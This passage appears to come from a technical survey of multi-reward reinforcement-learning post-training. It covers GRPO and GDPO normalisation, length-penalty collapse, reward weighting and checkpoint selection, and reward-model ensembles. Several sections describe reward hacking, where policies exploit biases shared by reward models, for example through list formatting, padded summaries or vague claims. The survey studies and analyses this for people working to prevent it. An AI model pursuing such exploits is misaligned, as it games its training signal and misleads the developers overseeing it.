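| Rollout | Correctness | Style score | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under GDPO |
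|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.301 | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| B | 1 | 0.302 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 0.303 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| D | 0 | 0.306 | −0.86 | 0.52 |

Under GDPO, differences of a few thousandths in style scores give a wrong answer the highest advantage and a correct one a negative advantage. The developer may want some of this effect if those differences reflect real quality, but if they are noise, it only harms training.

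*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower limit on the squared error in the estimated update. For noise of a given size, this limit is inversely proportional to both the variance of the rewards and the number of rollouts, so cutting the variance to a quarter makes the limit four times as large. If the rewards have no noise, the limit is zero, so the result matters more for learned reward models than for exact rules.

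Rewards based on exact rules can still gain too much influence. Normalisation puts success and failure 1.87 apart when a 0-or-1 reward succeeds on four of eight rollouts, but 2.83 apart when it succeeds on seven. Each format failure therefore counts for more when the policy almost always follows the format. In a four-rollout example from Wang and colleagues, a nearly saturated format reward still varies within the group, which causes GDPO to rank one answer above a more correct one.

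Adding more rewards dilutes the influence of correctness on the total. If GDPO normalises five uncorrelated rewards and weights them equally, each has a correlation of 0.45 with the total, compared with 0.71 when there are two. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' log of training runs, describes four failed attempts to use GDPO or variations on it, and attributes the failure of the plain version, which had five rewards, to dilution. Of the other three runs, one crashed or became unstable, one ran out of memory after about 213 steps without having learned anything, and one learned nothing in about 250 steps. The advice in the log is to give secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. These failures are weak evidence against GDPO, since one was partly a memory problem and the log gives only brief diagnoses.

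Normalising rewards separately can also reduce noise when two rewards conflict. Suppose one rollout scores (0.90, 0.10) and another (0.10, 0.91). The totals are 1.00 and 1.01, and GRPO turns that 0.01 gap into advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. GDPO gives both rollouts an advantage of zero because their normalised rewards cancel. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adopts GDPO partly for this reason, and relies on a small constant in the denominator to handle a single reward that barely varies. The constant works for an exact tie, but a typical value of 0.000001 has no noticeable effect on the style scores above.

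Keeping a reward small doesn't keep its advantages small. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents earned an additional reward for predicting what they would observe next, with a strict limit on the total per episode. GRPO normalised every step as a separate sample, in pools of up to 200 steps from four episodes. One value among n can have an advantage of at most (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for a pool of 4 and about 14 for a pool of 200, so a tiny reward on one unusual step can produce a large update.

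*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends discarding prompts whose rollouts score nearly alike, using reward models that discriminate better, or changing the standard deviation term. One such change is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. This removes the amplification, but in the tool-calling experiment it also left the model unable to produce the required format.

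### CorrGRPO: correlations in the denominator

*CorrGRPO* changes what GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum equals the variances of the individual rewards plus twice the covariance of every pair. Positively correlated rewards therefore enlarge GRPO's denominator and shrink the advantages, while negatively correlated rewards do the opposite. The paper regards this as useful, since a group's rewards carry less separate information when they rise and fall together. The trouble is that a covariance also depends on scale:

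covariance of two rewards = correlation × standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other

In the paper's example, two small-scale rewards have a correlation of 0.976 and a covariance of 0.171. A third reward has a correlation of only 0.110 with each of them, but its large scale gives it a slightly higher covariance with each, at 0.173. The third reward therefore dominates the denominator and can shrink every advantage in the group, including the part that comes from the smaller rewards.

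CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations:

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / √(sum of all entries in the correlation matrix)

The correlation matrix includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1. In the example, its entries sum to 5.39, so the denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32 and every advantage becomes 1.7 times as large.

The numerator stays the same, so CorrGRPO multiplies all of a group's advantages by one positive number, as the paper's appendix explains. This changes how much each prompt contributes to the update, but it can't break a tie or reverse GRPO's ranking of two answers to the same prompt. The large reward still determines most of the total.

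With a single reward, the denominator is 1, and CorrGRPO is the same as GRPO without the standard deviation. Scores of 0.301 to 0.306 then give advantages of a few thousandths, so the method doesn't amplify such near-ties. But advantages can become very large when rewards conflict. Suppose two of four rollouts earn only a reward worth 0.6 and the other two earn only a reward worth 0.2. The rewards have a correlation of −1, so the entries of their correlation matrix sum to zero. The published code adds 0.000001 before taking the square root, which makes the denominator 0.001 and the advantages ±200, where GRPO would give ±0.87. This problem was less likely in the paper's experiments, because they used rewards that mostly rise together or that have equal weights.

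The results were mostly better than GRPO's:

| Task and measure | GRPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Code, average of four benchmarks, 0.5B model | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| Code, same average, 7B model | 47.3% | 51.5% |
| Tool calling, average, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Agent usefulness and security, AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-3B | 60.1% | 89.6% |
| Agent usefulness and security, AgentDojo, Qwen3-8B | 80.3% | 79.6% |

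The AgentDojo score combines success at the user's task with resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads. With the 1.5B model, CorrGRPO also scored below GRPO on two of the four coding benchmarks, with 57.6% against 58.0% on one and 10.3% against 13.1% on the other. With the correlation step added to GDPO, the coding average fell slightly, from 48.9% to 48.2%.

The main comparisons leave out the method most similar to CorrGRPO, which is GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Some of the gain may therefore come from no longer amplifying small differences between nearly tied rewards, rather than from the correlations.

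### Collapse under length penalties

Developers often add a reward for brevity because reasoning models can use thousands of tokens on easy problems. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 such reward designs on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem for 1,200 steps. They counted a run as collapsed if its reasoning fell below 500 tokens on the MATH-500 benchmark and its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps.

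All eight methods with a length term that varied continuously on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that applied the length term only to correct answers or used a fixed length threshold. Another test kept the brevity bonus for correct answers the same and varied the weight of the length term on wrong ones. The model started with 88.8% accuracy on MATH-500 and an average response length of 5,553 tokens.

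| Weight on wrong answers | Collapse first marked at step | Final accuracy | Final tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first run) | none | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0 (second run) | 600 | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 600 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to group normalisation. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, correctness accounts for most of the spread in reward, so a small length penalty only slightly favours shorter wrong answers. When all 16 answers are wrong, length alone determines the advantages, however small its weight. At an accuracy of 20%, this happens in 2.8% of groups.

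These advantages stay bounded as the answers approach the same length, because the standard deviation shrinks in step with the differences. Their proof that the advantages grow without limit is therefore incorrect. With two rollouts the advantages always have the same size, and with 16 none can exceed 3.75. Rewarding brevity at full strength in every group of nearly equal-length answers could still do harm over hundreds of steps.

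Unless the printed reward formulas contain misprints, penalties on long wrong answers can't be the main cause of the collapse either. In the runs with weights of 0.01 to 0.10, the formula subtracts most from the shortest wrong answers, so it favours longer ones. This would explain why collapse came later as the weight rose, although each result comes from a single run. Of the published methods that collapsed, only one penalises long wrong answers as the paper's text describes, by subtracting 0.3 × length / maximum length from every answer. Another gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and a third also favours longer wrong answers.

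All these collapsed runs share a continuous bonus for shorter correct answers. When every answer in a group is correct, that bonus alone decides the update. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 will be entirely correct. Lee and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for the run that collapsed with no length term on wrong answers.

Fixed thresholds avoid this pressure because they give no extra reward for going further below the limit. If every answer is equally correct and within the limit, all the advantages are zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that thresholds are stable whether they apply to correct or wrong answers. The limit must also leave room for reasoning. In the experiment by Li, Woo and colleagues, a threshold of 200 tokens led one model to guess in nine tokens, whereas GDPO's 4,000-token threshold did not cause this collapse.

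Lee and colleagues also found a possible warning sign. In runs that later collapsed, the share of groups with no variation in reward rose above 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35%.

The paper's own method, ACOER (adaptive correct-only efficiency reward), gives the brevity bonus only to correct answers. It measures length against a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers, with a floor of 512 tokens. The bonus starts at a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.3 in the earlier runs. The weight rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and falls by 5% if accuracy drops by more than two points.

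ACOER cut the average length of MATH-500 responses by 62%, to 2,134 tokens, with an accuracy of 88.4%. On the hardest of the benchmark's five levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These figures come from one training run. The fixed bonus for correct answers was stable in one run and collapsed in another, so it would take several more runs to show that ACOER's stability comes from its adaptive budget and weight.

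## The extra settings that each reward brings

Like ACOER's brevity bonus, any reward added to a training run comes with several settings. The developer has to decide at least the following:

- Its weight relative to the other rewards.
- Its scale. The options include raw scores, scores divided by a constant, and scores normalised within each group.
- Any threshold or condition. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026), for example, a picture earns nothing if its CLIPScore is below a cut-off.
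- When it is active, both in which stage of training and on which prompts.
- The measure that picks the final checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training), since the old measure may not cover the new attribute.

Some of these choices need to be precise. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *DiffusionNFT* that the average CLIPScores for a range of image generators all lie between 0.237 and 0.295. Scores for individual pictures vary more, but a CLIPScore cut-off that is wrong by a few hundredths could still reject most pictures or almost none.

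### The cost of a search

With n rewards there are n − 1 weight ratios to choose, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which outputs score highest. A KL penalty makes the overall scale matter too. The objective is then

average of (w1 × r1 + ... + wn × rn) − β × KL

and doubling every weight has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. A developer can therefore fix one weight at 1, but has to choose the other n − 1 weights and β. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor in the weights, so β alone sets the strength of the penalty. It still needs a value. In their GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues used 0.001 for tool calling and 0.0005 for mathematics.

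Four rewards have three weight ratios to set. Trying every combination of five values for each ratio takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 training runs, and trying five values of β as well takes 625. Adding a fifth reward multiplies either number by five.

Each run can take a lot of computing. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports generating 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts at every training step. A run of 150 steps produces 172,800 pictures, and 125 such runs would produce 21.6 million. The paper reports results from a single random seed because of the computing required.

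Starting from a default and changing one ratio at a time takes 13 runs instead of 125, but it can miss settings that work only in combination. For example, a larger weight on beauty may be harmless only if the weight on faithfulness rises too. The results also may not carry over to another model, since a reward's influence depends on how much its scores vary among that model's outputs.

### When changing a weight does little

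Liu and colleagues tested how well weights control the trade-off between correctness and length in their mathematics experiment with DeepSeek-R1-7B. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and varied the length weight. The table shows the results on AIME; "too long" means over 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were too long.

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
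|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of answers that were too long, and that share didn't rise consistently. Only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then at least 95% of answers stayed within the limit. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose by about a point with each cut, but AIME is a small test, and average accuracy across all five benchmarks showed no steady trend.

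Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the rewards. When one reward is much easier than another, a model tends to maximise the easier one unless the weights differ enough to compensate. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 60% of the time with long reasoning but only 20% of the time within the length limit. With a length weight of w, long answers earn 0.6 on average and short ones earn 0.2 + w. At the table's weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, short answers therefore earn 1.2, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.45. Long reasoning earns a higher reward only at a weight of 0.25.

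Short answers get a higher total reward whenever the length weight is greater than the accuracy they give up. Training with a weight of 1.0 eliminated nearly all the overlong answers and lowered AIME accuracy by only 2 to 5 points. Even a weight of 0.25 was probably more than enough to favor short answers on many problems. Under GRPO, the size of the weight also has no effect in groups where all the answers are equally correct.

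The weight had more effect when only correct answers could earn the length reward. In the example, short answers then earn 0.2 × (1 + w), at most 0.4, so long reasoning earns more at all four weights. On problems where short answers are nearly as accurate as long ones, the weight determines which earns more. Liu and colleagues found that lowering this conditional reward's weight from 1.0 to 0.25 raised the share of overlong answers, averaged over the five benchmarks, from 10.7% to 20.2% under GRPO and from 4.9% to 13.8% under GDPO. The share rose fairly evenly under GRPO, but most of the increase under GDPO came with the first cut, to 0.75.

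### Schedules and weights in published recipes

Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards. They kept PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 active throughout and switched the other two on and off. Those two were GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions, and an OCR reward, which uses text recognition to check the writing in a picture.

| Stage | Iterations | Prompts | Additional reward |
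|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | General | None |
| 2 | 300 | GenEval | GenEval |
| 3 | 200 | General | None |
| 4 | 200 | GenEval | GenEval |
| 5 | 100 | OCR | OCR |

The training had stages for two reasons. GenEval and OCR need prompts that specify objects or text, so they can't score every picture. Zheng and colleagues also trained without classifier-free guidance, a standard sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. The generator's pictures were poor without it, so the researchers used the first stage to improve general quality.

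All the rewards had equal weights, with PickScore divided by 26 to bring it into the range from 0 to 1, but their influence still wasn't equal. Average PickScore rose from 20.5 to 23.8 over all of training, a gain of only 0.13 after the division, while GenEval rose from 0.24 to 0.94. The OCR reward was unstable in training, so Zheng and colleagues also changed an optimiser setting for that stage, making the policy that generates the training pictures follow the updated policy more slowly.

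The final model did well on all five rewards. However, the paper's ablation experiments vary the sampler, the loss and the update rule, but not the schedule, so they don't show which stages were necessary.

Ban and colleagues adapted the recipe to a much larger generator, FLUX.2 [dev], as a baseline. An AI judge gave the trained model a win rate of only 29% against the untrained generator. Their schedule differed from the published one. Each stage lasted 30 steps, the fourth stage used the OCR reward, and the fifth returned to the three general rewards. The low win rate still suggests that a schedule developed for one generator may need retuning for another.

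Other developers use simpler schedules. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces the five stages with one and gives equal weight to the normalised OCR, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 rewards. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) takes a plain average of rewards for image quality, text and objects, all scaled from 0 to 1. Its training has two stages, of 500 and 100 steps. The second raises the resolution to improve long text but keeps the same reward system.

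Some recent recipes use different weights for different kinds of prompt. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the weights of its alignment, aesthetic and portrait rewards for each category. *WeLM-Image* (2026) normalises four rewards separately, as in GDPO, then puts more weight on text rendering for typography prompts and on aesthetics and deformities for portraits. One set of weights then doesn't have to suit every prompt, but four rewards and ten categories would mean 30 weight ratios to set instead of three.

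Weights can also affect which prompts the developers keep. Before training, the WeLM-Image team discards prompts on which the combined reward is too high, too low or nearly constant, and that reward depends on the weights.

For image editing, *WeLM-Image* gives the exact coefficients:

reward = P × (0.4 + 0.4 × C + 0.2 × Q)

P measures how well the edit follows the instruction, C measures how well it preserves the rest of the picture, and Q measures visual quality, each from 0 to 1. An edit that follows the instruction perfectly but scores 0 on the other two still earns a reward of 0.4. A larger constant would give the policy less incentive to preserve the rest of the picture.

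*SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes a way to avoid weighting two rewards against each other. Its infographic model trains first on OCR alone, and in the final stage each prompt uses either the OCR reward or an aesthetic one. The proportion of prompts assigned to each reward has much the same role as a weight.

Equal weights can be good enough after normalisation. Ban and colleagues normalised rewards for human preference, faithfulness to the prompt and the absence of unwanted content, and gave each a weight of 1. The trained FLUX.2 model had a win rate of 64% or 58% against the original, depending on which preference model they used. With an OCR reward added, the same approach reached 55% and 54% on a second generator, Ideogram 4. They didn't compare other weights, so better ones may exist. Another setting in the recipe limits the reward for avoiding unwanted content to prompts that call for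 strict adherence.

### Choosing weights and checkpoints without rewarding exploitation

Searching for reward weights is itself a form of optimisation. The developer trains a policy with each set of weights and keeps the policy that scores best on some measure. If that measure shares a bias with one of the rewards, the search favours weights that lead the policy to exploit the bias.

The results from Zheng and colleagues show how closely some image scores are related. In the table, only the untrained generator uses classifier-free guidance. UnifiedReward is an AI model that scores picture quality.

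| Training reward | GenEval | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.285 | 0.279 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| GenEval only | 0.98 | 0.271 | 0.251 | 0.68 | 2.91 |
| PickScore only | 0.53 | 0.270 | 0.315 | 1.29 | 3.40 |
| Five rewards, in stages | 0.94 | 0.293 | 0.331 | 1.49 | 3.49 |

Training on PickScore alone raised the HPSv2.1, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores, but the generator became worse at getting objects right. A developer who used ImageReward to choose between the two single-reward runs would pick the PickScore one and might never notice the decline.

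Zheng and colleagues describe ImageReward and UnifiedReward as "out-of-domain" measures for the five-reward run. The training didn't use them directly, but they clearly overlap with PickScore. Their rise may reflect better pictures or a bias that all the scores share. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that widely used rewards for aesthetics, preference and prompt match share a weakness in detecting structural faults, so a held-out score of the same kind can miss those faults too.

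Keeping a score out of the training objective does not by itself make it an independent check. *ReCAST* (2026) evaluates checkpoints with ImageReward and an aesthetic score, neither of which influenced their training. This rules out direct optimisation of those scores, but the training rewards include HPSv2, which belongs to the same family as ImageReward.

A held-out measure also loses its independence once a developer uses it to choose the weights or the checkpoint. Ban and colleagues tested five checkpoints from each run on 1,000 prompts and reported the one with the highest win rate according to a Gemini model. If the checkpoints were no better than the original and their errors were independent, the best of five would still appear to win about 51.8% of the time, and the best of 125 about 54%.

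They then had GPT-5.4 judge the chosen checkpoints again. The policy trained only on their own preference model fell from 50.7% to 41.7%, while the one trained only on PickScore rose from 46.1% to 51.7%. The two judges disagreed about which reward had worked better, so the second was not simply harsher.

Small tests make selection even less reliable. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 8 points with 36 independent samples and about 2 points with 500.

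A good held-out measure should be trained on different comparisons from the training rewards and built on a different pretrained backbone. If it is an AI judge, it should use a different model and different questions. It should be run on prompts that the policy didn't train on, and it shouldn't be used to choose the reward weights or the checkpoint.

New human ratings can meet most of these requirements. Ban and colleagues entered their models in a public leaderboard where people compare pictures without knowing which model made them. One version of their FLUX.2 model scored 1,190, compared with 1,133 for the original. But one of their reward models had been trained on about 5 million earlier votes from the same site. The leaderboard could expose that reward model's errors, but not a preference that the site's voters share and other users don't.

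### Whether adaptive methods reduce the number of settings

Adaptive methods replace fixed weights with rules that have their own parameters. AMRP, from Yuan and colleagues, has six. Three control how strongly it responds to shortfall, volatility and progress. The others are the update rate of its running averages, the number of steps between weight updates, and a small constant that prevents division by zero. Three rewards have only two weight ratios, so AMRP has more settings than the weights it replaces. It still has six when developers add rewards, so it would have fewer settings than there are ratios only with eight or more rewards.

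Yuan and colleagues also used different values for different tasks. They set the volatility parameter to 1.0 for mathematics, 0.7 for one citation dataset and 0.5 for the other, and the shortfall parameter to 5, 7 and 10 respectively. In open-ended conversation, AMRP updated its weights every 10 steps instead of every step.

The number of settings matters less than how much damage a poor choice can do. Even the worst of the 12 AMRP configurations in the mathematics experiment beat both sets of fixed weights. The default did best, scoring 3.3 points above the average of the other 11. But Yuan and colleagues compared the configurations on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, so if they chose the default for its score there, its accuracy of 60.7% is probably inflated.

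AMRP made the initial choice of weights less important. With fixed weights, doubling the relative weight on accuracy changed the result by 8.4 points. When Yuan and colleagues built the same preference into AMRP throughout training, accuracy was 60.2%, half a point from the default. When they used it only for the starting weights, accuracy was 57.4%. These figures all come from single runs. Results with fixed weights are not always so sensitive. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a fourfold change in the length weight moved average accuracy by about a point.

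With adaptive rules, changing another setting can also change the weights indirectly. If a developer shortens the length limit, more answers will fail it, the average length score will fall, and AMRP will put more weight on length relative to accuracy, even though the developer may have wanted only a different limit.

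## Averaging reward models that predict the same preference

A group of reward models that predict the same preference is called an ensemble. Its members are easy to weight because they can all count equally. If the policy finds an output that one member overrates, the others may score it correctly, so averaging reduces the reward the policy gets for producing it. This protects against reward hacking only to the extent that the members make different mistakes.

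### How much error averaging removes

Suppose each of n models has an error with variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, then dividing by n², gives

variance of the average error = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five models leaves 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84, or 84%, of a single model's error variance. Adding more models shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below 80%.

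| Correlation of errors | Error variance left with 5 models | With 100 models | Number of independent models that 5 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 80.2% | 1.2 |

In the earlier example, half of a single model's measured gain is real. Averaging five models raises that share to 83% if their errors are independent, but only to 54% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

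Afrin and Shihab (2026) estimated in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that four automatic judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. They measured those errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge's scores looks like an error that all four share. The four could therefore be worth somewhat more than 1.5 independent judges.

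They also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose five models all score long answers one point too high. Their scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as human ratings or a check of the final answer, can distinguish the two cases.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. The first takes the mean. The second, worst-case optimisation, takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

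reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies the rules to four invented outputs, with λ = 0.5.

| Output | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models agree | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| One model scores far too high | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| One model scores far too low | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
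| All models score too high | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The mean cuts a single model's error to a fifth, but the second output still scores higher than the first, and a policy could raise its reward further by increasing that model's score. The other two rules remove this incentive, but they can also reject good outputs. In the third row, one model's low score gives a probably good output the lowest worst-case score in the table. None of the rules helps when all the models are wrong about the same output.

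Taking the minimum also only works well if the models share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. If one model scores every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others, it will usually supply the minimum, and the others will then have no influence. The mean doesn't have this problem. To give the models a shared zero point, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

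### Two experiments from 2023

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The five proxies in an ensemble had the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. In a second version, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

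The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates and proxy reward models of 44 million parameters. Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so the shape of the curves is better evidence. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when candidates were chosen by the ensemble's mean score, but not when they were chosen by its worst-case score or by the mean with a penalty for disagreement.

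With PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included the disagreement penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards outputs that only some of the proxies overrated. Ensembles of four and five performed about equally well in most cases, and ensembles of three did worse.

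This design favours ensembles because a bias in the gold model doesn't count as an error. The flipped labels are random, whereas human raters often err in a consistent direction.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text that each model saw. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" takes its five members from different pretraining runs. The members of a "fine-tune ensemble" come from the same pretraining run and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, like those of Coste and colleagues.

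On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more on outputs that one of them had selected. When a model selected the summary it scored highest out of 64, it scored that summary 2.21 points above a random one. Other models from the same pretraining run scored it 1.96 points above a random one, and models from other runs scored it only 1.68 points above. Models from the same pretraining run therefore have more errors in common.

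The ensembles' results follow the same order. The table shows how often the selected output beat an ordinary output of the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. All figures are for the largest size, 3 billion parameters.

| Reward used to select | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
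| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The mean did best here, whereas Coste and colleagues found the conservative rules safer with noisy labels. The two results may be compatible, because conservative rules probably help more when the individual models are unreliable. At the smallest size, 220 million parameters, the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty slightly outperformed the mean on summaries, and Coste and colleagues' main proxies were smaller still.

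The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those comparisons. Ensembles again beat single models on both tasks. The advantage of pretrain over fine-tune ensembles was statistically significant for summaries but not for assistant answers.

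Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the ensembles. In one comparison on the assistant task, using the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025. The larger reward model's score for the resulting policy fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with a fine-tune ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretrain ensemble. The pretrain ensemble made the decline much smaller but did not prevent it.

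### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific exploits that survived averaging. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data were formatted as lists, but after training against a pretrain ensemble, the share was roughly 50%. Three of the five members produced a similar share when used alone, so a bias can dominate the mean without being equally strong in every member. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. In the third task, which rewarded summaries of news articles for being factually consistent with the source, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, since vague sentences are hard to contradict. Ensembles gave only small improvements on that task, and the type of ensemble made little difference.

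Disagreement penalties don't catch these exploits because the reward models agree about them. People slightly preferred longer summaries, and every model learned this from the comparisons. When the policy wrote summaries much longer than any the models had seen, every model extrapolated the trend and scored them highly. Ensembles tend to estimate their uncertainty well for borderline cases among familiar outputs, but their members can all be wrong about unfamiliar ones.

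Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of this for the exact solution to KL-penalised training. If the models' errors average out to zero, the policy trained on the mean score approaches the quality of one trained on the true reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so using four times as many models halves it. If the models share a bias, the policy converges just as reliably to the one the biased reward would produce.

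The guarantee for unbiased errors is weak when the KL penalty β is small. It includes a constant that, for rewards between −1 and 1, can be as large as e^(2/β)/β, which is about 7 at β = 1 but nearly 5 billion at β = 0.1. The theorem therefore shows what an ensemble can fix in principle, but it is little help in estimating how many models a real training run would need.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

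A score ensemble has to run every member on every rollout. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by merging the reward models into one. It fine-tunes several copies of the same pretrained network, then averages each parameter across the copies. (These parameters are also called weights, but they are different from the weights in a weighted sum of rewards.) With two copies, a parameter that is 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other becomes 0.4 in the merged model. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single copy.

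Averaging the weights works because fine-tuning changes them only a little, so each weight keeps roughly the same role in every copy. Two networks pretrained separately may store the same function in different places, and averaging their weights would corrupt it. WARM therefore can't use the pretrain ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues found most effective. Ramé and colleagues instead create variety by changing settings such as the learning rate, the data order and the checkpoint where fine-tuning starts.

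When the copies' parameters are close together, averaging them gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the copies' scores. The two methods differ in how they treat features that only some copies have learned. In a simplified two-layer network, a feature that a fine-tuning run learns with probability p has an influence proportional to p in the averaged scores but to p² in the merged model, because merging scales down both the layer that detects the feature and the layer that uses it. The influence of a feature that 90% of runs learn falls from 0.90 to 0.81, while that of a feature that 20% learn falls from 0.20 to 0.04. Ramé and colleagues expect the rarer features to include most of the quirks that a model uses to memorise wrong labels. When they flipped 25% of the training labels, merged models reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than score ensembles did and were more accurate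 on summaries from unfamiliar policies.

By the same argument, merging can't remove a length bias that every run learns. That bias has p = 1 and keeps its full influence, while rarer features, including useful ones, lose influence. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that a merged model would probably keep such a bias. Merging also leaves no separate scores to compare, so a developer can't penalise disagreement between them.

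In the reinforcement-learning test on Reddit summaries, a policy trained on six merged reward models beat one trained on the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the AI model that had labelled the reward models' training data, so the test would not expose that model's biases. Merging ten models instead of six delayed the eventual decline but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues tested score ensembles of only two models to save compute. Merging two models beat the two-model ensemble, but the experiment doesn't show how six merged models compare with an ensemble of six.

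### Newer versions and tests

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the variety inside one network. They start from a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer has several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Their method has four steps:

1. Copy each of the chosen layers' feed-forward blocks eight times. One copy, the shared expert, is always active, and the router chooses among the other seven.
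2. Train the enlarged model on human comparisons, with two, four or six of the seven routed experts active for each token.
3. Use 1,000 of the comparisons to learn how much each routed expert should count.
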